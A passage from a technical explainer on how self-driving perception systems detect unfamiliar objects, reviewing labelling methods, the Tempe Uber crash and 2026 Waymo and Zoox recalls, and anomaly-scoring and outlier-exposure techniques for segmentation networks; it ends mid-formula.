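The count would be lower if the developer used broader types. If the developer logs deer, dogs and sheep all as "animal", many of the types seen only once disappear, and a car may not need a more specific label in order to brake. Broad classes are therefore a sensible way to reduce the number of rare types, but they help less with the rarest objects, which may have little in common except that they are on the road. And most of the 630 objects of new types encountered each day are harmless.

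### The case for labelling anyway

Someone who prefers labelling to detection can accept all of this and still argue that a model only has to recognise enough of the dangerous types to make the remaining risk tolerable. They can add that developers now have better tools for achieving this than they did in 2016.

A fleet of cars can itself collect images of rare objects. If 10,000 cars each drive two hours a day, sampling one frame per second gives 72 million frames a day, so something that appears in one frame in ten million turns up about seven times daily. It would probably never appear in a research dataset. Only 345 of BDD100K's roughly 10,000 labelled segmentation images were taken at night. The cars cannot upload everything, but they can run a small search model and send back the frames that match. Carion and colleagues did something similar with web images. They looked for rare concepts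 in a catalogue of 22.4 million based on Wikidata, and repeatedly searched for images on which the latest version of SAM 3 at each stage failed.

Software can also add rare objects to existing images. Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, cut objects that were already outlined out of COCO images and pasted them into Cityscapes images. They trained the last layer of a segmentation network to give the pasted objects' pixels low scores for the listed classes. They also redrew the objects in the visual style of Cityscapes, because otherwise the network can learn to detect the difference in style.

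They measured the result by average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision against recall for anomalous pixels, where higher is better. On the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, AP rose from 18.8% without this training to 51.8% with plain pasting and 67.4% with restyled objects. The method did much worse on Road Anomaly, a set of real photographs that look less like Cityscapes. AP stayed below 50% there, and at a threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels, the detector also flagged more than 35% of the normal ones.

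In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) went further and generated the objects. They asked ChatGPT for a list of things that would be unusual in a street, used an image generator to add them to real street photographs, and used a text-driven detector to put a box around each one. That detector also caught cases where the generator had added nothing, or had added another car instead of a penguin. This produced 10,702 images containing 15,604 synthetic objects, with hardly any manual work beyond spot checks. They then trained a detector with one extra class for everything unusual.

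On the road obstacle images of OoDIS, which are real photographs, this detector found 474 of 557 objects and raised 471 false alarms. The same kind of detector trained on the original photographs, without synthetic objects, found 142 objects and raised 144 false alarms. On the anomaly images, the detector trained with synthetic objects found slightly fewer objects than the other, 419 against 445 out of 731, but raised 1,222 false alarms instead of 6,772. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the quality of the boxes mattered more than the number or kind of synthetic objects. If that holds up, the list does not have to include the exact object that later appears on the road.

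### Knowing what to look for

These methods reduce the time it takes to draw labels, but they help less when people don't know what to look for. A search model on a car needs a query, SAM 3 needs a noun phrase, and ChatGPT's list of unusual objects covers only the objects on it. Ilyas and colleagues point out the same limit in open-vocabulary detectors.

Cityscapes shows the difference between the cost of outlining rare objects and the cost of finding them. Its annotators labeled caravans and the other rare classes, but the benchmark leaves these classes out because they had too few examples, and it would have done so even if outlining were cheaper.

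SAM 3's automatic checks showed a similar pattern on new kinds of images. The model that checked mask quality worked without further training, but the model that checked whether any matching objects had been missed needed some human supervision for each new kind of image. Even that task was easier than finding unknown objects on a road, because the model was given a phrase describing what to look for.

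A developer can also search without naming an object, by collecting every frame from the cars in which the driver braked hard or the segmentation model seemed not to recognise something. Hard braking finds only the objects that a driver reacted to, and it doesn't show which pixels to label. The second search would find more, but a rule that picks out objects the model has no class for is itself a detector of unseen classes. It runs in a data centre instead of in the car, so a false alarm takes a few seconds of a reviewer's time and doesn't make anyone brake. Both teams also used their synthetic scenes to train a detector, so in neither case is labelling an alternative to detection.

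### From flagged objects to new classes

Chan and colleagues tested how far this cooperation can go in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*. They trained a network on 17 Cityscapes classes and withheld "person" and "rider", so that people became an unseen class. They then ran it on images it had not trained on and tried to add people to its list without drawing a single label:

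1. A second model estimates how good each region of the label map is and flags the regions that look wrong.
2. The method cuts each flagged region out of the photograph and passes it through an image classifier, which turns it into a long vector of features.
3. Two standard techniques compress each vector to a point on a plane, so that regions that look alike end up close together.
4. A clustering algorithm looks for crowded spots, where at least 15 points lie within a set distance of one another. The densest cluster becomes the new class.
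5. The pixels of the regions in that cluster receive the new label, and the network trains again with an eighteenth output.

The cluster contained 91 regions showing people, taken from 76 images. Fully annotating 76 images to the Cityscapes standard would take about 114 hours, though labelling only the people would take less. Retraining raised the network's IoU for people from zero to 41.4%. The phrase "without manual labels" applies only to the street images, because the classifier in step 2 was trained on ImageNet, which was labelled by hand.

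*Towards Unsupervised Open World Semantic Segmentation* (Uhlemeyer, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2022) applies the same procedure to more classes and compares it with networks trained from the start on manual labels for every class. The guardrails come from A2D2, which has more country roads and motorways than Cityscapes.

| Withheld class | IoU, learned from flagged objects | IoU, with manual labels |
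|---|---|---|
| Human | 39.8% | 72.9% |
| Bus | 44.7% | 76.7% |
| Car | 81.3% | 94.9% |
| Guardrail | 46.1% | 74.6% |

For most of these classes, the network used fewer than 100 new images. Although the results are good for a method that needs no annotators, they are poor for a car that has to avoid people. Annotators could realistically use the clusters to decide what is worth labelling, and Chan and colleagues propose adding a small amount of human labelling afterwards.

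The guardrail result also required manual labels for the known classes on the new roads. Without them, guardrail IoU fell to 20.9%. The procedure therefore doesn't remove the cost of labeling new conditions, which ACDC showed to be the higher cost.

It also depends on what the first step flags. Uhlemeyer and colleagues found that the network overlooked many of the withheld people and gave them the label of whatever was behind them, such as road. The first step had no odd region to flag, so those people never reached the cluster. The objects this version misses therefore include those with the most dangerous wrong label. This weakness comes from the particular scoring method, and Chan and colleagues expect one that scores every pixel to do better.

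The clustering step also works only for types of object that recur. Scooters and boat trailers would eventually form clusters, but a type that appears only once in the log cannot, because the algorithm requires 15 similar examples. The Good-Turing estimate counts exactly those types that occur once.

### Changing the class list

Adding a class also changes how the model treats the old ones. The new output competes with all the others for every pixel, and retraining on new examples can make a network lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To guard against this, Chan and colleagues penalised the network for changing its probabilities on the old classes and mixed old training images in with the new ones.

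This worked on average, with the mean IoU of the 17 old classes falling only from 68.6% to 68.2%. But the share of motorcycle pixels that the network found fell from 62.9% to 36.6%, and for bicycles it fell from 87.2% to 70.6%. The original network had labelled many people as motorcycles or bicycles, and the new one used both labels more sparingly. Of the pixels it labelled "motorcycle", 64.4% were correct, up from 28.6%. The new network is arguably better overall, but it misses nearly two thirds of the motorcycle pixels, which the average over all classes does not show.

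A developer would therefore have to test every class again after adding one, probably in every condition in which the car drives. The developer may also have to review old training images if they show the new class under a catch-all label. None of these experiments measures the cost of that work. Uhlemeyer and colleagues warn that nobody should modify a safety-relevant network without supervision, because they cannot rule out a significant drop in its performance.

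Adding a class costs about the same whether it appears a thousand times a day or once a year, and cheaper outlining does not reduce that cost. The expense is clearly justified for scooters. For an object that a fleet has seen once, it makes more sense to handle the encounter without giving the object its own class.

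## What has happened when deployed systems met the unexpected

Self-driving cars on public roads have already encountered unexpected situations, some of which led to investigations or recalls. The records are relevant to two premises of the argument, that a wrong label can cause harm and that a system can respond safely after flagging something unfamiliar. None of them proves a failure of semantic segmentation alone, because an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, usually combines cameras with radar and lidar, and companies publish little about how it works internally. For example, a report may establish that a car drove into smoke but not which model mislabelled which pixels.

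The records often show roughly which step of a car's response failed. A car has to detect that something is there, interpret what it is and where it will go, and then act, usually by braking or steering. A detector of unseen classes helps mainly with the first two steps. If a car detects a hazard and then does the wrong thing, a better detector may not help.

### The Tempe crash

The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, in which an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The main source, the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last ten seconds before impact from the car's data.

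The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own ADS, including a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. Just before 10 p.m. the car was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lights. The woman was crossing from left to right, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

Uber's software labeled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant an unknown object. An ordinary segmentation model has no label for the unknown, though the comparison is inexact because Uber's software labeled whole objects rather than pixels.

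The software used an object's label to help predict where it would go. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal of continuing along that lane. It combined this goal with the object's previously detected positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and started again from one, which is not enough to calculate speed or direction. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and assumed that they would stay where they were, so it treated them as obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path.

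| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
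| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The radar detected the woman when the car was more than 100 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. By 5.2 seconds before impact, the system had labelled her "other", which is roughly what a perfect detector of unseen classes would output for an unfamiliar object. The label was wrong, because people were a known class, but it reflected the software's failure to identify her. It also made the prediction of her movement worse, because the system assumed that objects labelled "other" were not moving.

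The "bicycle" label, which lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, did not help either. The software had time to build up some history, but it treated a bicycle in a lane as travelling along that lane, so it predicted that she would stay to the left of the car. When the label went back to "other", she was partly in the car's lane. The software then treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction in which she was walking.

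According to the NTSB, the system did not apply the label "pedestrian" because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In Tempe, the software therefore encountered a familiar kind of object in a place where it did not allow for one. A detector of unseen classes is not meant to flag such an object.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes. The software can then use that history to predict the object's movement without knowing what the object is. Something that has moved two metres towards the car's lane in the past second or so will probably keep moving, whether it is a person, a bicycle or a deer.

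### Whether the car could have stopped

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

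Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

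A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. The label first became "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would have needed 19.9² / 14, or about 28 m, to stop. Assuming constant speed, it was 19.9 × 2.6, or about 52 m, from the point of impact.

| Seconds before impact | Distance available | Needed at 7 m/s² | Needed with the jerk limit as well |
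|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | about 52 m | about 28 m | about 42 m |
| 1.2 | about 23 m | about 27 m | about 40 m |

The simple formula assumes that full braking begins at once. Under Uber's jerk limit, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and in that time the car would have covered most of the extra distance in the last column. The available distances are also slightly too long, because the car was already slowing for a right turn. The NTSB puts the car 243 feet (74 m) from the impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, about 4 m closer than it would have been at constant speed.

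Even so, at 2.6 seconds the car could probably have stopped under both limits, with a third to half a second to spare for computer and brake delays. Stopping in 52 m takes an average deceleration of 3.8 m/s², so on these figures the situation was not yet an emergency by Uber's definition, and the one-second suppression need not have applied.

But the software did not brake at that moment because it predicted that the object would stay out of the car's lane. The arithmetic therefore shows the value of a correct prediction, but not that merely flagging something unknown beside the lane would have made the car stop. The software had already flagged something unknown there several times.

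With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car could not have stopped in time by braking at 7 m/s², but braking immediately at that rate would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph. With the jerk limit, the car would have hit her at about 34 mph. Police estimated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 m, just short of her, if the brakes had responded instantly. With a delay of little more than a tenth of a second, it would have reached her.

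A detector that worked from camera images alone might have had less time than these figures suggest. In the recording from the ADS's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar detected her. That leaves about 39 m, which is enough to stop at 7 m/s² but slightly too little with the jerk limit. (Video can make a scene look darker than it was. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the dashcam footage.)

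### The other safeguards in the car

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the labels, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the last time from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

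The Volvo also came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and applied the brakes 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Often the car avoided her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

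Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation tests the braking more than the perception. Volvo's system worked by recognising a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't show how the car would have responded to a sofa. Still, braking at 1.4 seconds would have made a large difference, whereas Uber's system was about to begin a one-second wait.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available again. It also let its own system brake as hard as its limits permitted when a collision was unavoidable. These changes and the one to tracking history dealt with how the system interpreted what it sensed and how it acted, and none of them depends on detecting unseen classes.

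### Smoke, construction zones and floodwater

Waymo and Zoox run taxis with no human driver who could take over. Three of their recalls from 2026 involved situations that the software handled badly. In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and these reports contain the companies' own accounts of what happened. Such a recall covers every vehicle running the faulty software, so the number of vehicles recalled is far larger than the number of known failures.

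Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox taxi came upon a fire scene on June 20 that was obscured by smoke and not closed off with cones. The taxi entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox said it had experienced no other event of this kind.

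This is the closest of the three to a failure of detection, although the car did eventually brake, so its system evidently registered something. It is less clear whether smoke was an unseen class. Zoox described the software update as an improvement to an "existing capability" of detecting heavy smoke, which suggests that smoke was a known hazard that the software missed in this case. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released the update on July 15.

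Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over their handling of construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the software may have failed to recognise the zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

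The objects in a construction zone, such as cones and signs, are mostly ordinary, so a detector of unseen classes may not flag them. The cars' software had to infer that a row of cones closes the lane behind it, and a label map could omit this even if every pixel were labelled correctly. If the software recognised the zone but gave priority to another hazard, the error occurred after perception.

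Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for a fix. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated June 17, lists the remedy as still under development, but Waymo later reported that it had begun updating cars on June 16. By June 29 every driverless car had the new software, which was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one, without waiting for a definite identification.

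The third recall covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles. On April 20, an empty car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the event in San Antonio, Texas. The flood swept the car away, according to a headline in FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis for glitch*.

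The system detected the water and identified it as possibly impassable, but the car slowed without stopping. A more sensitive water detector would not have corrected that response, although a better estimate of depth might have. Stopping on a fast road is also risky because other drivers don't expect it, and most wet patches are harmless. The developer has to decide how likely deep water must be before the car stops.

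Waymo's immediate remedy was to keep its cars away from roads and weather where they might encounter flooding. On May 11, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, and required an amended report.

The Tempe crash and the three recalls broke down at different steps:

| Case | Detecting | Interpreting | Acting |
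|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian | worked early | wrong labels, lost history, wrong path | suppressed braking, then slowed too gently |
| Zoox, smoke | missed or late | unclear | braked hard after entering the scene |
| Waymo, construction zones | unclear | did not recognise some zones | may have put other hazards first |
| Waymo, floodwater | worked | judged the water potentially impassable | slowed without stopping |

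The table relies on the companies' wording, and "detect" in a recall report may cover more than one step. Only the smoke recall clearly includes a failure to detect. None of the four is a clear example of a car hitting an object, like the sofa in the lane, because a model labelled it as road.

### What happened after the remedies

The construction-zone remedy did not end the problem. On November 5, 2026, little more than four months after the last car received the update, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because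 they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

Waymo stopped freeway service in other states too and filed two more recalls on November 19. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the recall for closed lanes had no remedy yet, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those events. The fleet had grown by then, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

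The November entries may have had a different cause from the earlier ones, but they are still a reason not to treat a software update as proof that a type of failure is gone. Construction zones are also among the best-known road hazards, and Waymo had a list of past failures to study and a reason to look for more. A developer has neither when preparing for an object that its fleet has never encountered.

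The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's instructions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The officer also belonged to a known class. If the software dropped the instruction when the officer was out of view, the fault would resemble the lost tracking history in Tempe, but this is a guess.

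Federal investigators are also examining nearly 3,000 Waymo cars after the company's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo deployed a fix in late 2025. Here too, the difficulty seems to be how the car should respond to a familiar object, because flashing red lights mean that drivers have to stop for a bus but don't change what class of object it is.

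### What incident records can show

A case enters these records when something goes visibly wrong and somebody reports it. If a model labels a deer beside the road as vegetation and the car drives past safely, the error probably leaves no public trace. The same is true if the model labels an unfamiliar object as "car" and the vehicle brakes for it. The records therefore leave out most wrong labels, including many on objects of unseen classes, as well as the cases where a system handled something unfamiliar well.

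The companies' accounts also tend to describe what the vehicle did without identifying which part of the system failed. "May not detect and respond to heavy smoke" could describe a camera model that labelled the smoke as sky, a lidar filter that removed it as noise, or a planner that did not act on a correct warning. Each would need a different repair. The NTSB could separate these steps in the Tempe crash because Uber gave it comprehensive data from the trip, whereas the recall reports contain no comparable data.

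Even a well-documented death gives only a very uncertain estimate of the death rate. Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop where the crash happened about 50,000 times. If they completed it each time, they covered about 560,000 miles with one death. By the standard statistical calculation for rare events, that is compatible with a rate anywhere from one death in 100,000 miles to one in 22 million. Choosing this route because somebody died on it also biases the estimate upwards. The estimate covers deaths of any kind, not just those involving unseen classes, and the woman killed in Tempe did not belong to an unseen class.

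Overall crash figures give only a rough sense of how often unfamiliar objects are involved, because they don't count those cases separately. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalised it. In one, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Only the remaining incident seems to have involved an unusual object, a bent bollard that stuck out from the bicycle lane into the test car's lane and was hit by the car.

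An analyst reading that list in early March 2018 would probably have worried about cars being hit from behind. The NTSB's summary does not explain why this happened so often, but cars that brake unexpectedly are more likely to be hit, so Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. Little in that mostly minor record pointed to the rare but serious fault that would kill someone later that month.

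The operators' general safety claims have the same limitation. Waymo says its technology performs better than comparable human drivers and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries. The L.A. Times' analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in the previous year as the fleet grew. Both findings could be true of a fleet that handles unseen classes well, or of one that handles them badly but rarely meets dangerous ones.

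These records all come from driving, so they don't measure how often segmentation models fail on unfamiliar images in hospitals or factories. They show that cars have responded dangerously to things their developers had not adequately prepared for, and that at least one person has died. They don't give a rate of harm from unseen classes. To estimate that rate, an operator would have to log every encounter with an object of an unseen class, including uneventful ones, and record the label the model gave the object and what the car did.

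## How a model can be made to flag unseen classes

A detector of unseen classes gives every pixel or region an anomaly score, which should be high for objects outside the class list and low for everything else. The system flags whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Some detectors calculate the score from the outputs of an ordinary segmentation model. Others retrain the model, compare the image with a record of what familiar things look like, or use a second, larger model. Every method assumes something about how unfamiliar objects differ from familiar ones, and one can usually use that assumption to predict an object that the detector will miss.

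### Scores from an unchanged model

The simplest detectors need only the K logits, z_1 to z_K, or the probabilities p_1 to p_K that softmax computes from them. Four scores are common:

- one minus the softmax confidence, 1 − max p_k
- entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k
- negative maximum logit, −max z_k
- energy, −log Σ exp(z_k)

The logit-based scores have minus signs because familiar pixels tend to have large logits. For the three example pixels from the discussion of softmax, the scores are:

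| Logits | 1 − confidence | Entropy | −Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 1) | 0.02 | 0.13 | −6 | −6.02 |
| (1, −3, −4) | 0.02 | 0.13 | −1 | −1.02 |
| (6, 6, 1) | 0.50 | 0.71 | −6 | −6.70 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so confidence and entropy are the same for a pixel with logits (6, 2, 1) as for one with logits (1, −3, −4). Maximum logit and energy each differ by 5 between these pixels, and both rank the second as more suspicious. A third pixel with logits (6, 6, 1), where two known classes both score high, is the most suspicious of the three by confidence and entropy. It is the least suspicious by energy, because both high-scoring classes add to the sum.

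Energy and maximum logit usually give similar results. The sum of the exponentials of the K logits is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large, so energy is at most log K below the negative maximum logit, or about 2.94 with 19 classes.

Both scores assume that unfamiliar objects produce lower logits than familiar ones, which ordinary training does not ensure. The assumption is plausible because a logit is large when a pixel's feature vector is long and points in the same direction as the class's weight vector, and an unfamiliar object may match none of the weight vectors well. However, Zhang and colleagues show obstacles that a standard network labels "road" with very high confidence, and they attribute this partly to the large share of road pixels in the training data. A grey box on asphalt, with features close to those of road, would probably go undetected by all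 four scores.

Common classes may also have higher logits, so a maximum logit that is normal for one class can be unusually low for another. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that takes little computation, called standardised max logits, which rescales the maximum logit separately for each predicted class. Suppose that "road" pixels have an average maximum logit of about 10, with a standard deviation of 1, while "pole" pixels average 6, with a standard deviation of 2. A maximum logit of 7 is then three standard deviations below average for road but half a standard deviation above average for pole.

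Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms at the outlines of objects by scoring each pixel by the gap between its highest and lowest logits. A pixel on the edge between road and sidewalk might have logits of (2, 2, −6). Its maximum is low enough to suggest an unfamiliar class, but its gap is 8, whereas an unfamiliar pixel with logits (1, 0, 0) has a gap of only 1. Like softmax, this score ignores the overall level of the logits, so (6, 2, 1) and (1, −3, −4) both get a score of 5. The score works if unfamiliar pixels have nearly equal logits, and Zhang and colleagues retrained the network to encourage that.

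All of these scores take very little computation once the model has run. Measuring the disagreement between several networks takes much more, because the car has to run each network on every image.

### Training for high entropy

Developers can also train a network to respond differently to objects outside its list of classes. They do not have examples of the unknown objects that will later appear on the road, so they use objects from another dataset instead, a technique called outlier exposure.

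Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, took their stand-ins from COCO. They removed every image that showed a class also found in Cityscapes, such as people or cars, as well as images that were too small. This left 46,751 images. In each of four rounds of training, they mixed 297 of these, chosen at random, with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, and they minimised the loss

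L = (1 − λ) · mean over Cityscapes pixels of [−log p_y] + λ · mean over COCO pixels of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k]

The Cityscapes term is ordinary cross-entropy, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The COCO term has no correct class, so it averages the negative log-probability over all K classes. It is lowest when every class has probability 1/K, which is also when entropy is highest. The weight λ, set to 0.9, determines how much the COCO term counts.

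With three classes, a stand-in pixel with logits (6, 2, 1) contributes a loss of about 3.02. A pixel with equal logits contributes the minimum, log 3, or about 1.10. The derivative of the COCO term with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K, which for the first pixel is 0.64 for the leading class and about −0.32 for each of the other two. Training therefore lowers the leading logit and raises the others until all three are equal. Because the derivatives add up to zero, the loss flattens the logits without directly lowering their overall level. This suits a detector that scores pixels by entropy, but one that uses energy would benefit more from a loss that also lowers the overall level.

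Once the network is trained, the detector divides the entropy by log K, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and flags pixels above a threshold such as 0.7. The same network produces the label map and the score, so detection adds very little computation at run time. The method does require retraining, which may make the network less certain about familiar things. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows trees and bushes to which a network trained this way gives high anomaly scores.

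Chan and colleagues expected such false alarms and added a filter. It joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and measures each region's size, its ratio of interior to boundary, and the average and variance of several measures of uncertainty. A logistic regression then estimates whether the region overlaps a real anomaly. The ratio helps identify false alarms along the outline of a parked car, for example, because they form a long, thin region with little interior. The regression is simple enough for developers to see how much each measurement contributed to a decision. But the filter can only remove flags, so it cannot recover an object that the entropy threshold missed. It may also discard a real obstacle that looks like noise.

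### Training to abstain

Another approach gives the network an extra output that means "none of the known classes". A plain extra class covers whatever resembles its training examples, such as the Cityscapes void pixels. PEBAL, a more flexible version by Tian and colleagues, adjusts for each pixel the penalty for choosing the extra output.

Let p_y be the probability of the correct class, p_a the probability of abstaining and E the pixel's energy over the known classes. The central part of the loss for a familiar pixel is then

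−log(p_y + p_a / a), where a = E²

The larger a is, the less abstaining reduces the loss. Suppose the network divides its probability equally between the correct class and abstention. On a pixel with an energy of −6, a is 36 and the loss is about 0.67. With an energy of −1, a is 1 and the loss is zero, so abstaining is as good as answering correctly. Training therefore does little to encourage abstention on pixels that strongly match a known class.

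A separate loss term pushes the energy of familiar pixels below one limit and the energy of stand-ins above a higher one. Unlike the entropy loss, this term acts directly on the level of the logits. Two further terms encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar energies and keep anomalies rare across the image.

Tian and colleagues also changed how the stand-ins were presented, by cutting single objects out of COCO images and pasting them into Cityscapes scenes. Each training image then contained both familiar and unfamiliar pixels. They argued that whole COCO images contain only anomalies, which makes training unstable and removes the street context. They retrained only the last block of the network, to protect its accuracy on the known classes.

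After training, PEBAL scores each pixel by its energy rather than its abstention output, and smooths the scores over neighbouring pixels. Zhang and colleagues later observed that the network assigns some anomalies to the abstention class, but not reliably. The abstention class therefore seems to serve mainly to train better logits.

Zhang and colleagues drop the extra class. During fine-tuning, they treat each logit as a separate yes-or-no answer to whether the pixel belongs to that class. On a stand-in pixel, the correct answer is no for all 19 classes. Their loss concentrates on the five highest logits, each of which adds −log σ(−2z_k), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A logit of 6 adds about 12, while a logit of −3 adds only 0.0025. All the logits can be low at once because no softmax forces the probabilities to sum to 1. Focusing on the highest five also targets the most dangerous mistake,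 predicting "road", because that class is often among them.

### Whether the network learns only the stand-ins

A network trained with outlier exposure may learn to recognise the stand-ins rather than unfamiliarity in general. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their test images contained dogs, which look somewhat like the cats in COCO. But the images also contained a traffic pylon, a bloated plastic bag and a piece of styrofoam, and they considered nothing in COCO to be similar to these. They also report that training on the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes, as earlier work had done, did not generalise to the other datasets they tested, because those objects are not varied enough. If this is right, the range of stand-ins matters more than whether they include the object that later appears.

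Training a network to separate street pixels from stand-ins also has a theoretical defence. Chan and colleagues point out in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* that changing how an image is encoded can change a density but not the ratio of two densities, because both are multiplied by the same factor. The network in effect estimates such a ratio, comparing how common an appearance is in streets with how common it is among the stand-ins, so the stand-ins define what counts as strange. An object that resembles neither set is still a problem, because the network has little data for estimating the ratio there.

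Another objection is that the network may learn to detect the pasting, since a cut-out object has hard edges and the wrong lighting. Those cues would not help it detect a real sofa. One response is to restyle the pasted objects, as Zhang and colleagues do.

Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that this kind of training has a deeper fault, which is that it teaches networks to look for unusual textures. A traffic cone or a rubbish bin has a familiar texture and is a hazard only because it stands in the lane. They therefore moved background objects from Cityscapes images onto the road. These objects match the camera style and look familiar, so they are out of the ordinary mainly because of their position. People then removed images in which an object floated or had the wrong perspective, leaving more than 6,000 for training.

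Moving a bin still leaves a cut edge around it, so the network could presumably still learn to look for edges. The method also has its own false alarms. In their failure cases, the detector flags a carriage and some distant mountains, which Mu and colleagues attribute to textures and layouts absent from training. (SegmentMeIfYouCan counts carriages as anomalies, so whether that alarm was false depends on the labelling rules.)

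### Comparison with familiar features

A detector can also store a summary of how each known class usually looks to the network and measure how far a new pixel is from all of them. Fontanel and colleagues use one prototype per class, a reference vector that represents the typical features of its pixels. They replace the network's last layer with one that computes the cosine of the angle between a pixel's feature vector f and each prototype w_k:

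s_k = (f · w_k) / (‖f‖ ‖w_k‖)

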